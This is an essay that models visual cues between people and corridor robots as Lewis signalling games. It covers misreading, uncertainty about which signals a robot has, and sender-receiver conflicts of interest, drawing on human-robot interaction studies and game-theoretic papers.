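# Visual cues between people and robots as a signalling game: what theory predicts when the cues are only partly understood

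## The signalling game and the robot's place in it

A signalling game is a mathematical model of communication between two parties. The sender knows some fact about the world, called the state, and shows a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and then acts. The philosopher David Lewis built the model to explain how signs can come to mean something without anyone explicitly agreeing on their meaning. In his 1969 book *Convention*, he was replying to W. V. Quine and others, who had argued that language could not have begun by agreement because the first agreement would already have needed a language. Robots that move among people raise a modest version of the same puzzle, since most people who meet them have not been taught what their lights, head turns and swerves mean.

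A delivery robot and a person approach each other along a corridor. The robot has a lamp on each side and will pass on its own left or right with equal probability. The person sees which lamp is lit but not which side the software has selected, and must choose a side to leave clear before they meet. If the robot takes that side, they avoid each other and each scores 1. Otherwise, each scores 0.

This is Lewis's game at its smallest: two states (the robot will go left or right), two signals (left lamp or right lamp) and two acts (keep off the left or keep off the right). A strategy is a complete plan, so the robot's strategy has to name a lamp for each state, and the person's an act for each lamp. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, writes out the four strategies that each side then has. In the corridor they give these average scores:

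| | Person keeps off the lit side | Person keeps off the unlit side | Person always keeps off the left | Person always keeps off the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot lights the side it will take | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Robot lights the side it will leave free | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Robot always lights the left lamp | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Robot always lights the right lamp | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. The two cells that hold a 1 are equilibria that Lewis called signalling systems, in which each state has its own signal and the receiver always acts correctly. In one, the lit lamp marks the side the robot is about to take, like a car's indicator. In the other, it marks the side left open to the person, like a green arrow over a free lane. Both equilibria are strict, meaning that a player who departs from either one alone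 does worse. The cells that hold a 0 are those where the robot uses one code and the person reads the other. A person who reads an indicator as an arrow gets in the way every time, and would do better to ignore the lamps.

The four cells at the lower right, where the robot always shows the same lamp and the person always keeps off the same side, are pooling equilibria. No information passes, and each side scores one half. Neither can improve its score by changing strategy alone, because the robot gains nothing by signalling well to a person who ignores the lamps, and the person gains nothing by watching lamps that carry no information. Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues, in *David Lewis in the Lab*, describe a variant with the same result, in which the sender picks a signal by coin toss whatever the state.

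Pooling loses fewer points when one state is more likely than the other. Let *p* be the probability that the robot goes left. A person who always keeps off the left scores *p* on average, and one who always keeps off the right scores 1 − *p*. Without the signal, the best possible average is therefore max(*p*, 1 − *p*), the probability of the more likely state. A perfect code scores 1, so it adds 1 − max(*p*, 1 − *p*). At even odds, the lamps add half a point per meeting. If the robot goes left nine times in ten, a person who ignores the lamps can already score 0.9, so they add only a tenth of a point.

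With three states, communication can also partly succeed. Suppose the robot has a third option, pulling into a doorway to wait, and a third signal, lighting both lamps, while the person has a third act, walking straight on. There are now six signalling systems, one for each way of matching three signals to three states. There are also partial pooling equilibria, in which some states share a signal. For example, the robot might light the left lamp when it will go left and both lamps when it will go right or wait, and never use the right lamp alone. The person keeps off the left on seeing the left lamp alone and otherwise walks straight on. If the three states are equally likely, this succeeds two thirds of the time, against one third for complete pooling. Neither the robot nor the person can do better by changing strategy alone. If the robot used the right lamp alone, the person would still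 walk straight on. If the person responded differently to the two lamps lit together, they would do no better, because the robot is equally likely to be going right or waiting. Because most meetings go well, the fault would be easy to overlook.

### Why either lamp code would do

Nothing in the table favours the indicator code over the arrow code. Lewis's account of convention starts from this indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his 1969 definition, which has five clauses. A regularity R in the way a population behaves in some recurring situation is a convention if the following hold every time, and if it is common knowledge that they hold (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on):

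1. all members of the population follow R;
2. each of them expects the others to follow it;
3. their preferences among the possible combinations of actions are roughly the same;
4. everyone prefers general conformity to R, provided that all but one at most conform to it;
5. everyone would prefer general conformity to some rival regularity R′, provided that all but one at most conformed to that instead, where nobody could follow both at once.

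If R is the indicator code, R′ is the arrow code, and the fifth clause makes the choice between them arbitrary. Lewis's best-known example is which side of the road people drive on. American drivers keep right because other drivers do, and would keep left if the others did. He grants that the highway patrol and the position of the steering wheel both favour the right, but holds that the practice is just as much a convention, since neither would outweigh the wish to be on the same side as everyone else. Car indicators similarly favour one lamp code in the corridor, but other codes could also work.

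A person need not be certain of the code to act on it. Lewis calculates that confidence above 50% is enough when success scores 1 and failure scores 0. In another of his examples, where a failed attempt to coordinate has a much worse outcome, the threshold is 90%.

*Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (Hart, Yedidsion and colleagues, 2018) describes a real counterpart of this encounter, in which service robots got in people's way in the corridors of the computer science building at the University of Texas at Austin. It also reports an experiment with LED turn signals in a mock hallway 1.85 metres wide. The robot always moved to its left, the side an oncoming person would take by following the American convention of keeping right, and it turned too late for anyone to react to the movement alone. Robot and person came into conflict in 90% of the runs. In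 other runs, the robot first made a turn at the far end of the hallway with its signal on and no explanation, and the figure fell to 20%. One demonstration can have such a large effect because, with two states and two signals, learning what one signal means also reveals the meaning of the other. The 90% is not comparable with the one half in the table, because these people already had a walking convention and the experiment deliberately made the robot violate it.

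It is doubtful whether a robot can be a party to a convention in Lewis's full sense. Four of the five clauses in his definition concern expectations or preferences, and he held that a child who conforms without a reason is not a party. Perhaps the parties are the people in the building and the engineers who chose the code. The mathematics requires less than the definition does. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* recounts how Brian Skyrms replaced Lewis's rational choosers and their common knowledge with natural selection or simple forms of learning, and the equilibria remain. The definition may be too demanding even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Tyler Burge's objection that a community can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists. Even so, *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as still arguably the received view.

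The corridor game depends on the assumption in the third clause. Sender and receiver have a common interest when they rank every outcome the same way. In *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) define this as both sides ranking the receiver's possible acts in the same order in every state. The robot's preferences here are those of whoever operates it, and the two sides easily agree because there are only two acts to rank and one of them ends in a blocked corridor. Their rankings can match even if the person minds a bruise far more than the operator minds a delay. They would no longer match if the person could also stand against the wall until the robot had gone, and an operator with a schedule preferred that to an ordinary sidestep but the person did not.

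### Cues, signals and a robot's gaze

The lamps are a simple case because they serve only as signals, whereas much of what people read in one another also serves another purpose. Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2019), in *Unclogging Our Arteries*, note that people look where they are about to walk to check that the way is clear, and that others can see them doing it. To find out how much passers-by depend on this, two of the researchers learned to walk one way while looking the other, and tried it in a busy student hallway. When gaze and path agreed, 13 of 43 encounters (30%) ended in a bump, a brush or a hasty sidestep; when they disagreed, 36 of 73 (49%) did. The difference is only just statistically significant, and the observer who classified the encounters belonged to the team, so the result is suggestive at most.

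A cue is any visible feature of a person or machine that an observer can use, whether or not anyone intends it to inform. A signal is a cue that its sender produces because of its effect on observers. The distinction comes from the study of animal communication, and Hegel, Gieselmann and colleagues applied it to robots in *Towards a Typology of Meaningful Signals and Cues in Social Robotics*. An observer may take a robot's jerky movement as a cue that it is poorly made. A blinking LED is a signal because an engineer put it there to guide the user.

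A robot's gaze can be a cue or a signal. If the corridor robot had a camera in its head and turned it left to look for obstacles before driving left, the movement would be a by-product of seeing, and therefore a cue. The Austin group instead built an animated head on a monitor, which turned 16.5 degrees towards the lane that the robot was about to enter. This turn had no effect on what the robot's sensors took in, so it was a signal, although a person in the corridor sees a turning head in both cases.

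When a robot's camera must look where the wheels are going, the head's direction is tied to the robot's direction of travel, and only the person has anything to learn. The tie is imperfect, since the camera may also turn towards a door. An animated head has no such tie. A programmer could change the code tomorrow by making the head look away from its path, and the only reason not to is that people already take its gaze to show where the robot is going. Some philosophers, including Cailin O'Connor, treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends on how likely a given solution was to emerge. On that view, people's existing habit of reading gaze this way makes it a much less arbitrary signal than a lamp.

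Holthaus, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Communicative Robot Signals*, doubt that the biologist's distinction between passive features and active displays helps designers, because roboticists create a robot's appearance and behaviour in much the same period and for communicative purposes. They prefer to ask whether the designer intended the message and how much interpretation it needs. Their argument seems right for a moulded smile, but less persuasive for the sway of a chassis that nobody designed to inform anyone. Their own scheme also allows for unintended messages.

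Whether a cue was intended hardly matters to the receiver. In *Nonverbal cues in human-robot interaction*, Urakami and Seaborn (2022) define a cue as anything to which a person assigns meaning, and add that a robot cannot avoid giving cues because people also interpret the absence of a behaviour. A corridor robot with both lamps dark is therefore giving a cue, whether or not its designers planned it.

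A robot has five main visual channels:

- **Gaze** is the direction of a head or eyes, physical or on a screen. One motion planner points the head towards where the robot will be four seconds later.
- **Lights** include turn signals on a chassis and rings of LEDs under a drone.
- **Posture** is a rich source in people, who shift their weight and turn their feet and pelvis before they change course. A humanoid robot can shrug or lean, but a wheeled box has almost no posture to read.
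- **Movement** is available to every mobile robot. Engineers can shape it into legible motion, from which an observer can tell the goal early.
- **Projection** puts the message on the floor, usually as an arrow along the intended path.

Any of these may admit several readings. Urakami and Seaborn recommend redundancy for that reason, with more than one channel carrying the same message.

### Misreading in both directions

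The person in the corridor is also a sender. Their eyes, shoulders and first step to one side show where they mean to go, and the robot has to choose its lane accordingly. This is the same game with the roles exchanged, and in a real corridor both games happen at once. If the person and the robot yield to the same side, they block each other, as two people sometimes do when they try to pass. According to the gaze paper by Hart and colleagues, many mobile robots can neither interpret human intentions nor make their own clear.

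In Lewis's basic game, the receiver always sees exactly the signal that the sender chose. In the corridor, the person may overlook the lamp, see it but apply the wrong code, or not know that lamps are part of the robot's repertoire, the set of signals it can produce. Reading accuracy, the probability that the receiver interprets a cue as the sender intended, then falls below 1.

The robot can also misread the person, which can make its own signals harder for the person to interpret. In the Austin gaze experiment, the team switched to a robot that detected people's legs less reliably. The robot therefore signalled at 4 metres, instead of the 7 metres in the group's earlier study, and the person had less time to interpret the signal.

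Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues, in *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork*, observed signalling in both directions in one experiment. Participants taught Leonardo, an expressive humanoid robot, the names of three coloured buttons by speaking and pointing, and then had it switch them on. Its vision system sometimes missed a pointing gesture because of long sleeves, a hurried movement, or a person who stood too near or too far away. In one condition the robot looked at the button the person pointed to, so people could tell at once when it had missed a gesture. In the other its eyes stayed straight ahead, and people discovered the mistake only when they asked the robot to do something with that button. The task took 101 seconds on average in the first condition and 175 in the second, with nine people in each. The second group also encountered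 twice as many errors, so quicker repair may not account for the whole difference. People in that group still often looked hard into the robot's eyes to see whether it was following them.

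## Mathematical models of a cue that may be misread

Suppose that the person in the corridor sometimes misreads the lamps. Let *r* be their reading accuracy, and assume for now that it is the same for both lamps. The rest of Lewis's game stays as it was, including the common interest. A person who acts on the lamp now scores *r* on average instead of 1. A person who ignores the lamps and plays the odds still scores max(*p*, 1 − *p*), the probability of the more likely state. Following the lamp is therefore the better policy only if

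*r* > max(*p*, 1 − *p*).

If the robot is equally likely to go left or right, reading its cue helps whenever the person is right more than half the time. If the robot goes left nine times in ten, even a person who reads the cue correctly 85% of the time would do better to ignore it and always keep off the left. In 1,000 meetings, the robot goes right 100 times, and the person reads 85 of those cues correctly. It goes left 900 times, and the person misreads 135 of those cues as "right". More than 60% of the apparent "right" signals are therefore mistakes.

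McLinn and Stephens (2006), in *What makes information valuable*, derived the same threshold for animals and tested it on captive blue jays. A jay chose between two stimuli, one of which led to food, while a third stimulus signalled the correct choice with some reliability. The experimenters varied this reliability and the background odds. The jays followed the signal when it was reliable and the odds were close to even, and ignored it when it was unreliable and the odds were lopsided, roughly as the model predicts. They also leaned towards ignoring the signal when following it and ignoring it were equally good, and sometimes ignored it when it would have helped. Pedestrians may behave differently, but the result is a reason to treat the threshold as a minimum.

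Looking at a lamp also takes effort. If that effort reduces the payoff by *k* points per meeting, *r* has to exceed the probability of the more likely state by more than *k*. In *An experimental analysis of receiver economics*, McLinn and Stephens added this reduction to their model and ran a further experiment with jays.

### Unequal stakes

The corridor game treats all failures alike, but at a crossing point, stepping in front of a robot that does not stop is much worse than waiting for one that would have stopped. Suppose waiting scores 0, going ahead of a robot that yields scores 1, and going ahead of one that does not yield scores −*L*. A person who believes with probability *b* that the robot will yield has an expected score of *b* − (1 − *b*)*L* from going, which is positive only if *b* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). That threshold is 0.5 when the two mistakes are equally bad and 0.95 when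 a collision is 19 times as bad as a needless wait.

Suppose the robot yields in 80% of encounters and *r* is 0.7. Bayes' rule gives the belief that a person should hold after reading the cue as "yielding":

(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 0.90.

The person who needs 0.95 still waits, and would go only if *r* were at least about 0.83. The table gives the belief, after each reading of the cue, that the robot will yield.

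| Reading accuracy | Belief after reading "yielding" | Belief after reading "not yielding" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.31 |

A cue changes what a person does only if the belief they need before going lies between the two figures in the same row. At an accuracy of 0.7, someone who needs 0.95 always waits and someone who needs 0.5 always goes, so the cue helps neither. It does help someone for whom a collision is three times as bad as a needless wait, which means they need 0.75. That person gains an average of 0.20 per encounter by going every time and 0.38 by following the cue.

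Hernández and von Stengel (2012), in *Nash Codes for Noisy Channels*, give the general rule for a receiver who may misread a signal. For each state, the receiver multiplies the state's prior probability, the stake in getting that state right, and the probability of seeing the observed signal in that state. The best response is to act on the state with the largest product. At the crossing, the products are 0.8 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.56 for yielding and 0.2 × 19 × 0.3 = 1.14 for not yielding, so the person waits. *Reliability and the value of information* similarly concludes that animals that cannot control how reliable their information is should be choosier as misinformation becomes more harmful.

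The rule also covers cues with different error rates for each state, and the kind of error can then change whether a person crosses. Suppose people recognise every yielding robot as yielding, but also take 30% of the others for yielding. Belief after a "yielding" reading rises only to 0.93, and the cautious person waits. If people instead miss 30% of the yielding robots but mistake only 10% of the others, belief reaches 0.97 and the person crosses. An engineer who wants cautious people to cross should therefore first make it less likely that people mistake a robot that will not yield for one that will. A single figure for reading accuracy, such as an experiment might report, does not show which kind of error people make.

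Hernández and von Stengel mainly study which codes are equilibria when signals can be misread. Suppose a robot signals with three flashes, each long or short, and the person misreads each flash one time in ten, independently of the others. If three short flashes mean left and three long ones mean right, going by the majority gives the correct answer 97.2% of the time. If short, short, long means right instead, only the last flash distinguishes the two messages, and accuracy falls to 90%. Both codes are equilibria. Hernández and von Stengel prove that with two symbols and independent errors, every code is an equilibrium, provided that the receiver decodes as well as possible and breaks ties consistently. People who had settled into the worse code would therefore gain nothing by changing it on their own. With three or more symbols, some codes are unstable, for instance because the sender could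 get a message across more reliably with an unused signal.

The gain from 90% to 97.2% depends on the errors being independent, but a person looking at a phone misses all three flashes. The same caution applies to the advice that a robot should repeat its message in several channels.

### When the accuracy itself is uncertain

So far the person has known *r* exactly. Bauch (2023), in *Underreaction and dynamic inconsistency in communication games under noise*, drops this assumption. Sender and receiver have a common interest but know only a range for the probability of error, and each prepares for the worst case within it. The sender's best code does not change, but the receiver reacts less to a signal once it arrives than they had planned to, and stays closer to the act they would have chosen on the prior odds alone. Once a person holds an informative signal, the worst possibility is that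 it reached them by mistake, so they behave as if errors were more common. Bauch proves this for squared-error losses. In the crossing example, a person this cautious who knew only that *r* lay between 0.7 and 0.9 would act as if it were 0.7, and would wait.

A person may also give a robot's signals less weight than Bayes' rule does, whatever their accuracy. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025) models a human driver who meets an automated vehicle at a two-way stop. The driver's belief is a weighted average of the prior and the full Bayesian result. The weight on the Bayesian result, θ, is between 0 and 1 and represents trust. In the crossing robot example, a person who needs a belief of 0.95 would wait unless θ were at least 0.75, even if the cue were perfectly accurate. At an accuracy of 0.9, they would need a θ of about 0.87. The model takes each driver's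 θ as known and fixed, which simplifies the calculation, but a vehicle would have no obvious way of knowing a stranger's θ.

### A person who does not know which lamps the robot has

All these models assume that the person knows which signals the robot could have shown, but people who meet an unfamiliar robot often do not. *What Does a Meow Mean?* (2026), a study of a nonverbal companion robot, attributes much of the difficulty of interpreting the robot's signals to this uncertainty about the range of possible messages.

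The economists Andreas Blume and Oliver Board modelled this problem in *Language Barriers* (2009). In their model, chance decides which signals a sender has available, and only the sender learns the outcome. One signal, which can be silence, is always available. Their first example translates easily to the corridor. The state is the share of the corridor's width that the robot is about to take up, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person decides what share to leave clear, and both sides lose the square of the difference between the two shares. Every robot can stay dark, but only a fraction *f* have a lamp they can light. The person knows *f* but not whether this robot has a lamp.

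A robot with a lamp leaves it dark when it needs less than some cutoff *θ* of the width, and lights it when it needs more. (This *θ* has nothing to do with trust.) Three conditions then fix the equilibrium:

- On seeing a lit lamp, the person knows that the state lies between *θ* and 1, and leaves the midpoint, (1 + *θ*)/2.
- On seeing no light, the person leaves the average width needed by all robots that would look like this. That includes every robot without a lamp, whose average need is ½, and the robots with a lamp whose need is below *θ*. The average is [(1 − *f*)/2 + *fθ*²/2] / [(1 − *f*) + *fθ*].
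- A robot that needs exactly *θ* must be indifferent between the two signals, so *θ* lies halfway between the two responses.

Together they give

*θ* = (4*f* + √(9 − 8*f*) − 3) / 4*f*.

| Share of robots with a lamp | Cutoff for lighting it | Width left on seeing no light | Width left on seeing a light |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.833 |
| 0.1 | 0.659 | 0.488 | 0.829 |
| 0.5 | 0.618 | 0.427 | 0.809 |
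| 0.9 | 0.539 | 0.309 | 0.770 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.750 |

When half the robots have lamps, a person who sees no light leaves 0.427 of the width, because the robot may have little to report or may have no lamp. A person who knew that the robot had a lamp and had left it dark would leave 0.309, and one who knew that it had no lamp would leave 0.5. A lit lamp is not ambiguous in this way, since only a robot with a lamp can light one.

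The uncertainty also changes how robots with lamps should use them. Because people now leave more room for a dark robot, a robot that needs 0.55 of the width does better to stay dark than to light its lamp, which would make people leave 0.809. A lit lamp comes to mean that the state is in the top 38%, instead of the top half.

In the equilibrium, the average loss is 0.061, moderately higher than the 0.052 it would be if people could tell which robots had lamps. With no communication, it would be 0.083, so the lamps still provide about 72% of their possible benefit. A standby light that showed which robots had a signal lamp could recover the rest, but only among people who knew what the standby light meant. Optional lamps on vehicles raise the same question.

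### A robot that does not know which signals the person can tell apart

A person may also fail to distinguish signals that the robot treats as different. Blume's later paper *Correlation through Language Games* (2025) calls this not understanding the signals, and uses "misunderstanding" for a person who tells them apart but draws the wrong distinction. In the corridor game, reading accuracy below 1 represented misunderstanding, because the person acted on a definite but sometimes wrong reading. A person who does not understand the signals knows that they are missing something and can hedge.

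Blume and Board work through an example with three signals. Suppose the robot can show a steady light, a slow flash or a fast flash, and everyone recognises the steady light. With probability *c*, the person cannot tell a slow flash from a fast one, and the robot does not know whether the person can. States and losses are as before. The robot shows the steady light for states from 0 to a cutoff *θ* and divides the remaining states between the two flashes.

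The split between the flashes is simple. A person who cannot tell them apart responds to both in the same way, so only the people who can distinguish them affect the choice, and the boundary falls in the middle of the remaining range, at (1 + *θ*)/2. To find *θ*, consider a robot that needs exactly that width. If it shows the steady light, the person leaves *θ*/2, and the error is *θ*/2. If it shows the slow flash, a person who recognises it leaves (1 + 3*θ*)/4, an error of (1 − *θ*)/4. A person who does not recognise it leaves the middle of the whole flashing range, (1 + *θ*)/2, an error of (1 − *θ*)/2. The robot must expect the same loss from both signals:

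(*θ*/2)² = *c*[(1 − *θ*)/2]² + (1 − *c*)[(1 − *θ*)/4]².

The right-hand side equals (1 + 3*c*)(1 − *θ*)²/16. Taking square roots gives *θ*/(1 − *θ*) = √(1 + 3*c*)/2, and hence

*θ* = √(1 + 3*c*) / (2 + √(1 + 3*c*)).

If everyone can tell the flashes apart, *θ* is 1/3 and each signal covers a third of the states. If half the people confuse them, *θ* is 0.44. As *c* approaches 1, *θ* approaches 1/2, its value with only two signals. The robot uses the signal that everyone understands for more states, because a person who sees a flash might have to guess within a wide range of states.

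The compromise again leaves some robots with a signal they would change if they had more information about the person. When almost everyone confuses the flashes, a robot that needs 0.47 of the width shows the steady light. It would do better to switch signals if it learned that this person could tell a slow flash from a fast one. The same is true of any robot that needs between 7/16 and 1/2 of the width.

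Blume and Board point out another equilibrium of the same game, in which the steady light stands for the middle third of states and the flashes for the two ends. No robot would want to change its signal if it learned which signals the person could tell apart. The code is still poor, because a person who confuses the flashes learns from either one only that the state is at one end or the other, and can do no better than leave half the width. With *c* at 0.5, the average loss is 0.046, compared with 0.016 when the flashes stand for neighbouring states. An engineer who knows which two signals people mix up should give them similar meanings.

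Adding signals does not always help. In another of their examples, almost every person confuses a fourth signal with one of the other three, though which one varies from person to person. The sender never uses the fourth signal in the best equilibrium. If the uncertainty is instead about which signals the sender has available, and sender and receiver have a common interest, the best equilibrium uses every available signal.

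### Indeterminate meaning in the best equilibrium

Lewis noted that one can describe a signal in a simple game either by the state it indicates or by the act it calls for. A lit left lamp means both "I am going left" and "keep off the left". Blume and Board call these the signal's indicative and imperative meanings. In the examples above, uncertainty about what each side can say or understand disturbs both meanings, and Blume and Board prove that this holds more generally.

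Their result on indicative meaning concerns games of common interest in which the sender has private information about its repertoire. These games always have a best equilibrium, in which every sender uses all its signals and each of them produces a different response. If every possible repertoire that includes silence has positive probability, learning the sender's repertoire would always change the receiver's response to at least one signal. The proof needs only mild assumptions about preferences, mainly that the receiver's best act changes when they can rule out part of the range. Squared-error losses satisfy these assumptions.

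The corresponding result for imperative meaning is narrower. It applies when the receiver very probably understands every signal, every pattern of confusion has some chance of occurring, and the game without confusion has finitely many best equilibria. Under these conditions, there is always a signal that the sender would sometimes replace if it knew what this receiver could distinguish. Without such conditions the result can fail, for example when a signal is so confusing that nobody uses it.

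The published version of the paper, *Language Barriers* (2013), calls the phenomenon indeterminacy of meaning, meaning that a signal mixes information about the state with information about how well a party commands the language. Surprisingly, this mixture is optimal. In the lamp example with *f* at 0.5, if engineers adopted a simpler rule by which a lit lamp always meant "more than half the width", people would adjust their responses and the average loss would rise slightly, from 0.061 to 0.0625. A clear rule for the robots that have lamps gives up a useful adjustment and cannot remove the ambiguity of the robots that have none. The paper also finds that communication can suffer badly even when it is common knowledge that both sides command the language well enough.

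### What each side knows about the other's knowledge

Even if the person knows that the robot has a lamp, the robot's best signal depends on whether its designers expect the person to know this. An intermediate case in the 2009 paper gives an idea of the size of this effect. Half the senders have three signals and half have two, and the receiver may have learned which kind it is facing. A sender with three signals would ideally split the states at 1/3 and 2/3. If it is sure that the receiver doesn't know its repertoire, it moves the lower cutoff to 0.360. If it thinks the receiver might know, it chooses a cutoff between 1/3 and 0.360.

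*Higher-Order Uncertainty About Language* (Blume and Board, 2013) extends this to further levels of uncertainty. In its first example, which has two signals, the ideal cutoff is 0.5. If the sender has both signals but is unsure whether the receiver knows this, it sets the cutoff at 0.549. If the sender is sure the receiver knows, but unsure whether the receiver knows that it is sure, it sets the cutoff at 0.510. The distortion shrinks with each level and disappears only with common knowledge, which Lewis included in his definition of convention.

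It does not always shrink. In another example, a customer in a hardware shop wants a bow saw, a hacksaw or general advice. The customer can always ask for "a saw" and may also know the term "bow saw". Ideally, a customer who knows both terms would ask for a "bow saw" only when wanting one. But a clerk who hears "a saw" from someone who may know no other word will sensibly show a general selection, so a customer who wants a hacksaw does better to ask for a "bow saw", and the clerk responds by bringing both a bow saw and a hacksaw. When each further level of mutual knowledge is much rarer than the one before, customers keep doing this at every level. The average score stays at 25/3, whereas common knowledge of the vocabulary would allow 26/3.

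Even so, Blume and Board conclude that with common interest these further levels of belief hardly matter on average. If the receiver can nearly always guess the sender's repertoire correctly, the best equilibrium does almost as well as it would under common knowledge, whatever each side believes about the other's beliefs, because losses at the higher levels are either small or rare. For a robot's designers, it therefore matters far more that people know which lamps the robot has than that the robot knows they know. This conclusion depends on common interest. When interests are even slightly misaligned, the same uncertainty can stop communication altogether, although in other cases of conflict noise can improve it.

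An average can hide failures in particular encounters. Blume (2018), in *Failure of common knowledge of language in common-interest communication games*, asks when sender and receiver can get the best outcome every time. This can be impossible even if both know that there are enough signals to convey everything relevant. It becomes possible if they have what Blume calls a rich language, in which the set of available signals is large relative to the number of states of knowledge that the sender believes the receiver thinks the sender might be in. Roughly, a robot needs more signals than it has facts to report, and the less certain it is about what people think it knows, the more spare signals it needs. Weaker conditions are enough if only the average outcome matters.

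### What the models assume about a passer-by

The strongest assumption in these models is that both sides know the probabilities. In Blume and Board's model, the person may not know the robot's repertoire, but both the person and the robot know how common each repertoire is, and each knows that the other knows. Hernández and von Stengel likewise assume that the prior odds, stakes and error rates are common knowledge. But a visitor who has never seen a delivery robot has no estimate of *f*.

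A person who overestimates how many robots have lamps can do worse than one who ignores the lamps. Suppose half the robots have lamps and use them as the equilibrium prescribes, but the person assumes that every robot has one and that it lights for the upper half of states. The person then leaves 0.25 of the width for a dark robot and 0.75 for a lit one. The average loss is 0.087, slightly worse than the 0.083 of a person who never noticed the lamps and always leaves half the width. The extra loss comes from the robots without lamps, because the person assumes that a dark robot needs little room.

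The two sides may also disagree about how often each state occurs. *Binary Signaling under Subjective Priors and Costs as a Game* (2018) finds that this disagreement need not matter when sender and receiver each respond to the other's strategy, as long as neither rules out a state that the other thinks possible. When the sender commits to its code in advance, small differences in priors or aims can change the outcome. The second case seems closer to that of a robot whose signals were programmed before it met anyone.

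Equilibrium is a demanding assumption because it requires each side to know the other's strategy. Blume argues in *Meaning in Communication Games* (2022) that equilibrium alone does not determine what a message means. The corridor game has this problem, since nothing in it favours one lamp code over the other. Without some existing language to start from, he argues, people would fail to communicate even with perfectly aligned interests. A robot's lamp can borrow its meaning from car indicators, but a coloured ring has much less to borrow from. Even familiar meanings may not be enough. In 2024, Blume, Noussair and Ye tested a common-interest game in which messages had obvious meanings but were not certain to be available. According to the abstract on the University of Arizona's *Andreas Blume* page, equilibria in which receivers ignore messages fitted behaviour better than the efficient equilibria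 did.

Squared error is a further simplification because it treats leaving too little room as no worse than leaving too much. A person who minds a bump more than a detour would leave a dark robot more room than the tables show. Blume and Board also draw the state and the repertoire independently, but in a building where only the large robots have lamps, a person could learn something from a robot's size about whether it has a lamp.

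Players in these models don't learn the language while using it. Blume's 2025 paper explicitly assumes that they become no more articulate or discerning as the game goes on. But in the Austin turn-signal experiment, one unexplained demonstration prevented most of the conflicts, so how accurately a person reads a cue can change within a single encounter.

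## Mathematical models of a sender and receiver who want different things

A delivery company may want people to leave its robots more room than is best for those people, because extra room lets a robot keep up its speed. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a sender can still convey when both sides know their aims differ.

The earlier game about the width of the corridor needs a change only to the robot's payoff. When the robot needs a share *t* of the width, the person would still like to leave exactly *t*, but the robot now does best if the person leaves *t* + *b*, where the bias *b* is the extra room that the operator wants. The robot's payoff falls by the square of the difference between the share the person leaves and *t* + *b*. Sending a signal does not reduce the robot's payoff, and for now the person reads every signal correctly.

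Exact reporting cannot be an equilibrium under these conditions. If people believed the reports, a robot that needed 0.4 would report 0.4 + *b*. People who knew this would subtract *b*, and the robot would then gain by adding more than *b*. Crawford and Sobel prove that every equilibrium divides the states into intervals, and that a signal reveals only which interval the state is in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects a mistake in the proof, but the theorem still holds.

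Suppose the robot has one lamp, which it leaves dark below a cutoff *θ* and lights above it. The person leaves *θ*/2 on seeing no light and (1 + *θ*)/2 on seeing one. A robot that needs exactly *θ* wants *θ* + *b*, and it is indifferent if that lies halfway between the two responses:

*θ* + *b* = ½[*θ*/2 + (1 + *θ*)/2], and hence *θ* = ½ − 2*b*.

With *b* at 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the person leaves 0.15 for a dark robot and 0.65 for a lit one. The person's average loss is 0.0308, compared with 0.0208 if the two sides wanted the same thing and 0.0833 with no communication. A robot that needs 0.35 lights its lamp, although the person would lose less by leaving 0.15.

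The cutoff falls to zero when *b* reaches ¼. Every robot then lights its lamp, so the lamp conveys nothing, and adding more lamps would not help. By the same condition at each boundary, every interval must be 4*b* wider than the one below it, so *N* intervals fit only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. A bias of 0.01 allows at most seven intervals, 0.05 allows three, and 0.1 allows two.

This hurts the operator too. In any equilibrium, the robot's average loss is the person's average loss plus *b*², so before the state is known, both sides prefer the more informative equilibrium. An operator who could convince people that *b* was zero would benefit.

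### Why missed signals can help

Misreading and uncertainty about the robot's lamps only did harm when robot and person wanted the same thing, but they can do some good when there is a conflict of interest. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, work through an example with *b* at 0.1. In their model an error replaces the signal with a random one, but they point out that lost signals have the same effect.

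In the corridor example, the robot has an amber lamp and a red one, and people miss a lit lamp one time in 126. The robot stays dark if it needs less than 0.04 of the width, shows amber from 0.04 to 0.32, and shows red above that. A person who sees a lamp leaves the robot the midpoint of the matching interval, which is 0.18 for amber and 0.66 for red. When the person sees no light, there is a 16% chance that they missed a lit lamp, which raises their best response from 0.02 to 0.10.

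That increase makes the third interval possible. A robot that needs 0.04 wants 0.14, which is halfway between 0.10 and 0.18, so it is willing to stay dark. If people never missed a lamp, they would leave a dark robot only 0.02, and the same robot would switch to amber. The finer code reduces the person's loss by about 0.0028, while the missed signals themselves add 0.0004 and the person's hedging adds 0.0015, so the loss is 0.0300 instead of 0.0308.

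With *b* at 0.3, perfectly visible lamps convey nothing. But if people miss 7 lit lamps in 52, a robot with one lamp can leave it dark below 2/15 of the width and light it above that. The person leaves 0.30 of the width for a robot that looks dark and 0.57 for one that looks lit, and the average loss falls from 0.083 to 0.070. Blume and colleagues show that for any bias between ¼ and ½, some equilibrium is better than silence at every level of noise.

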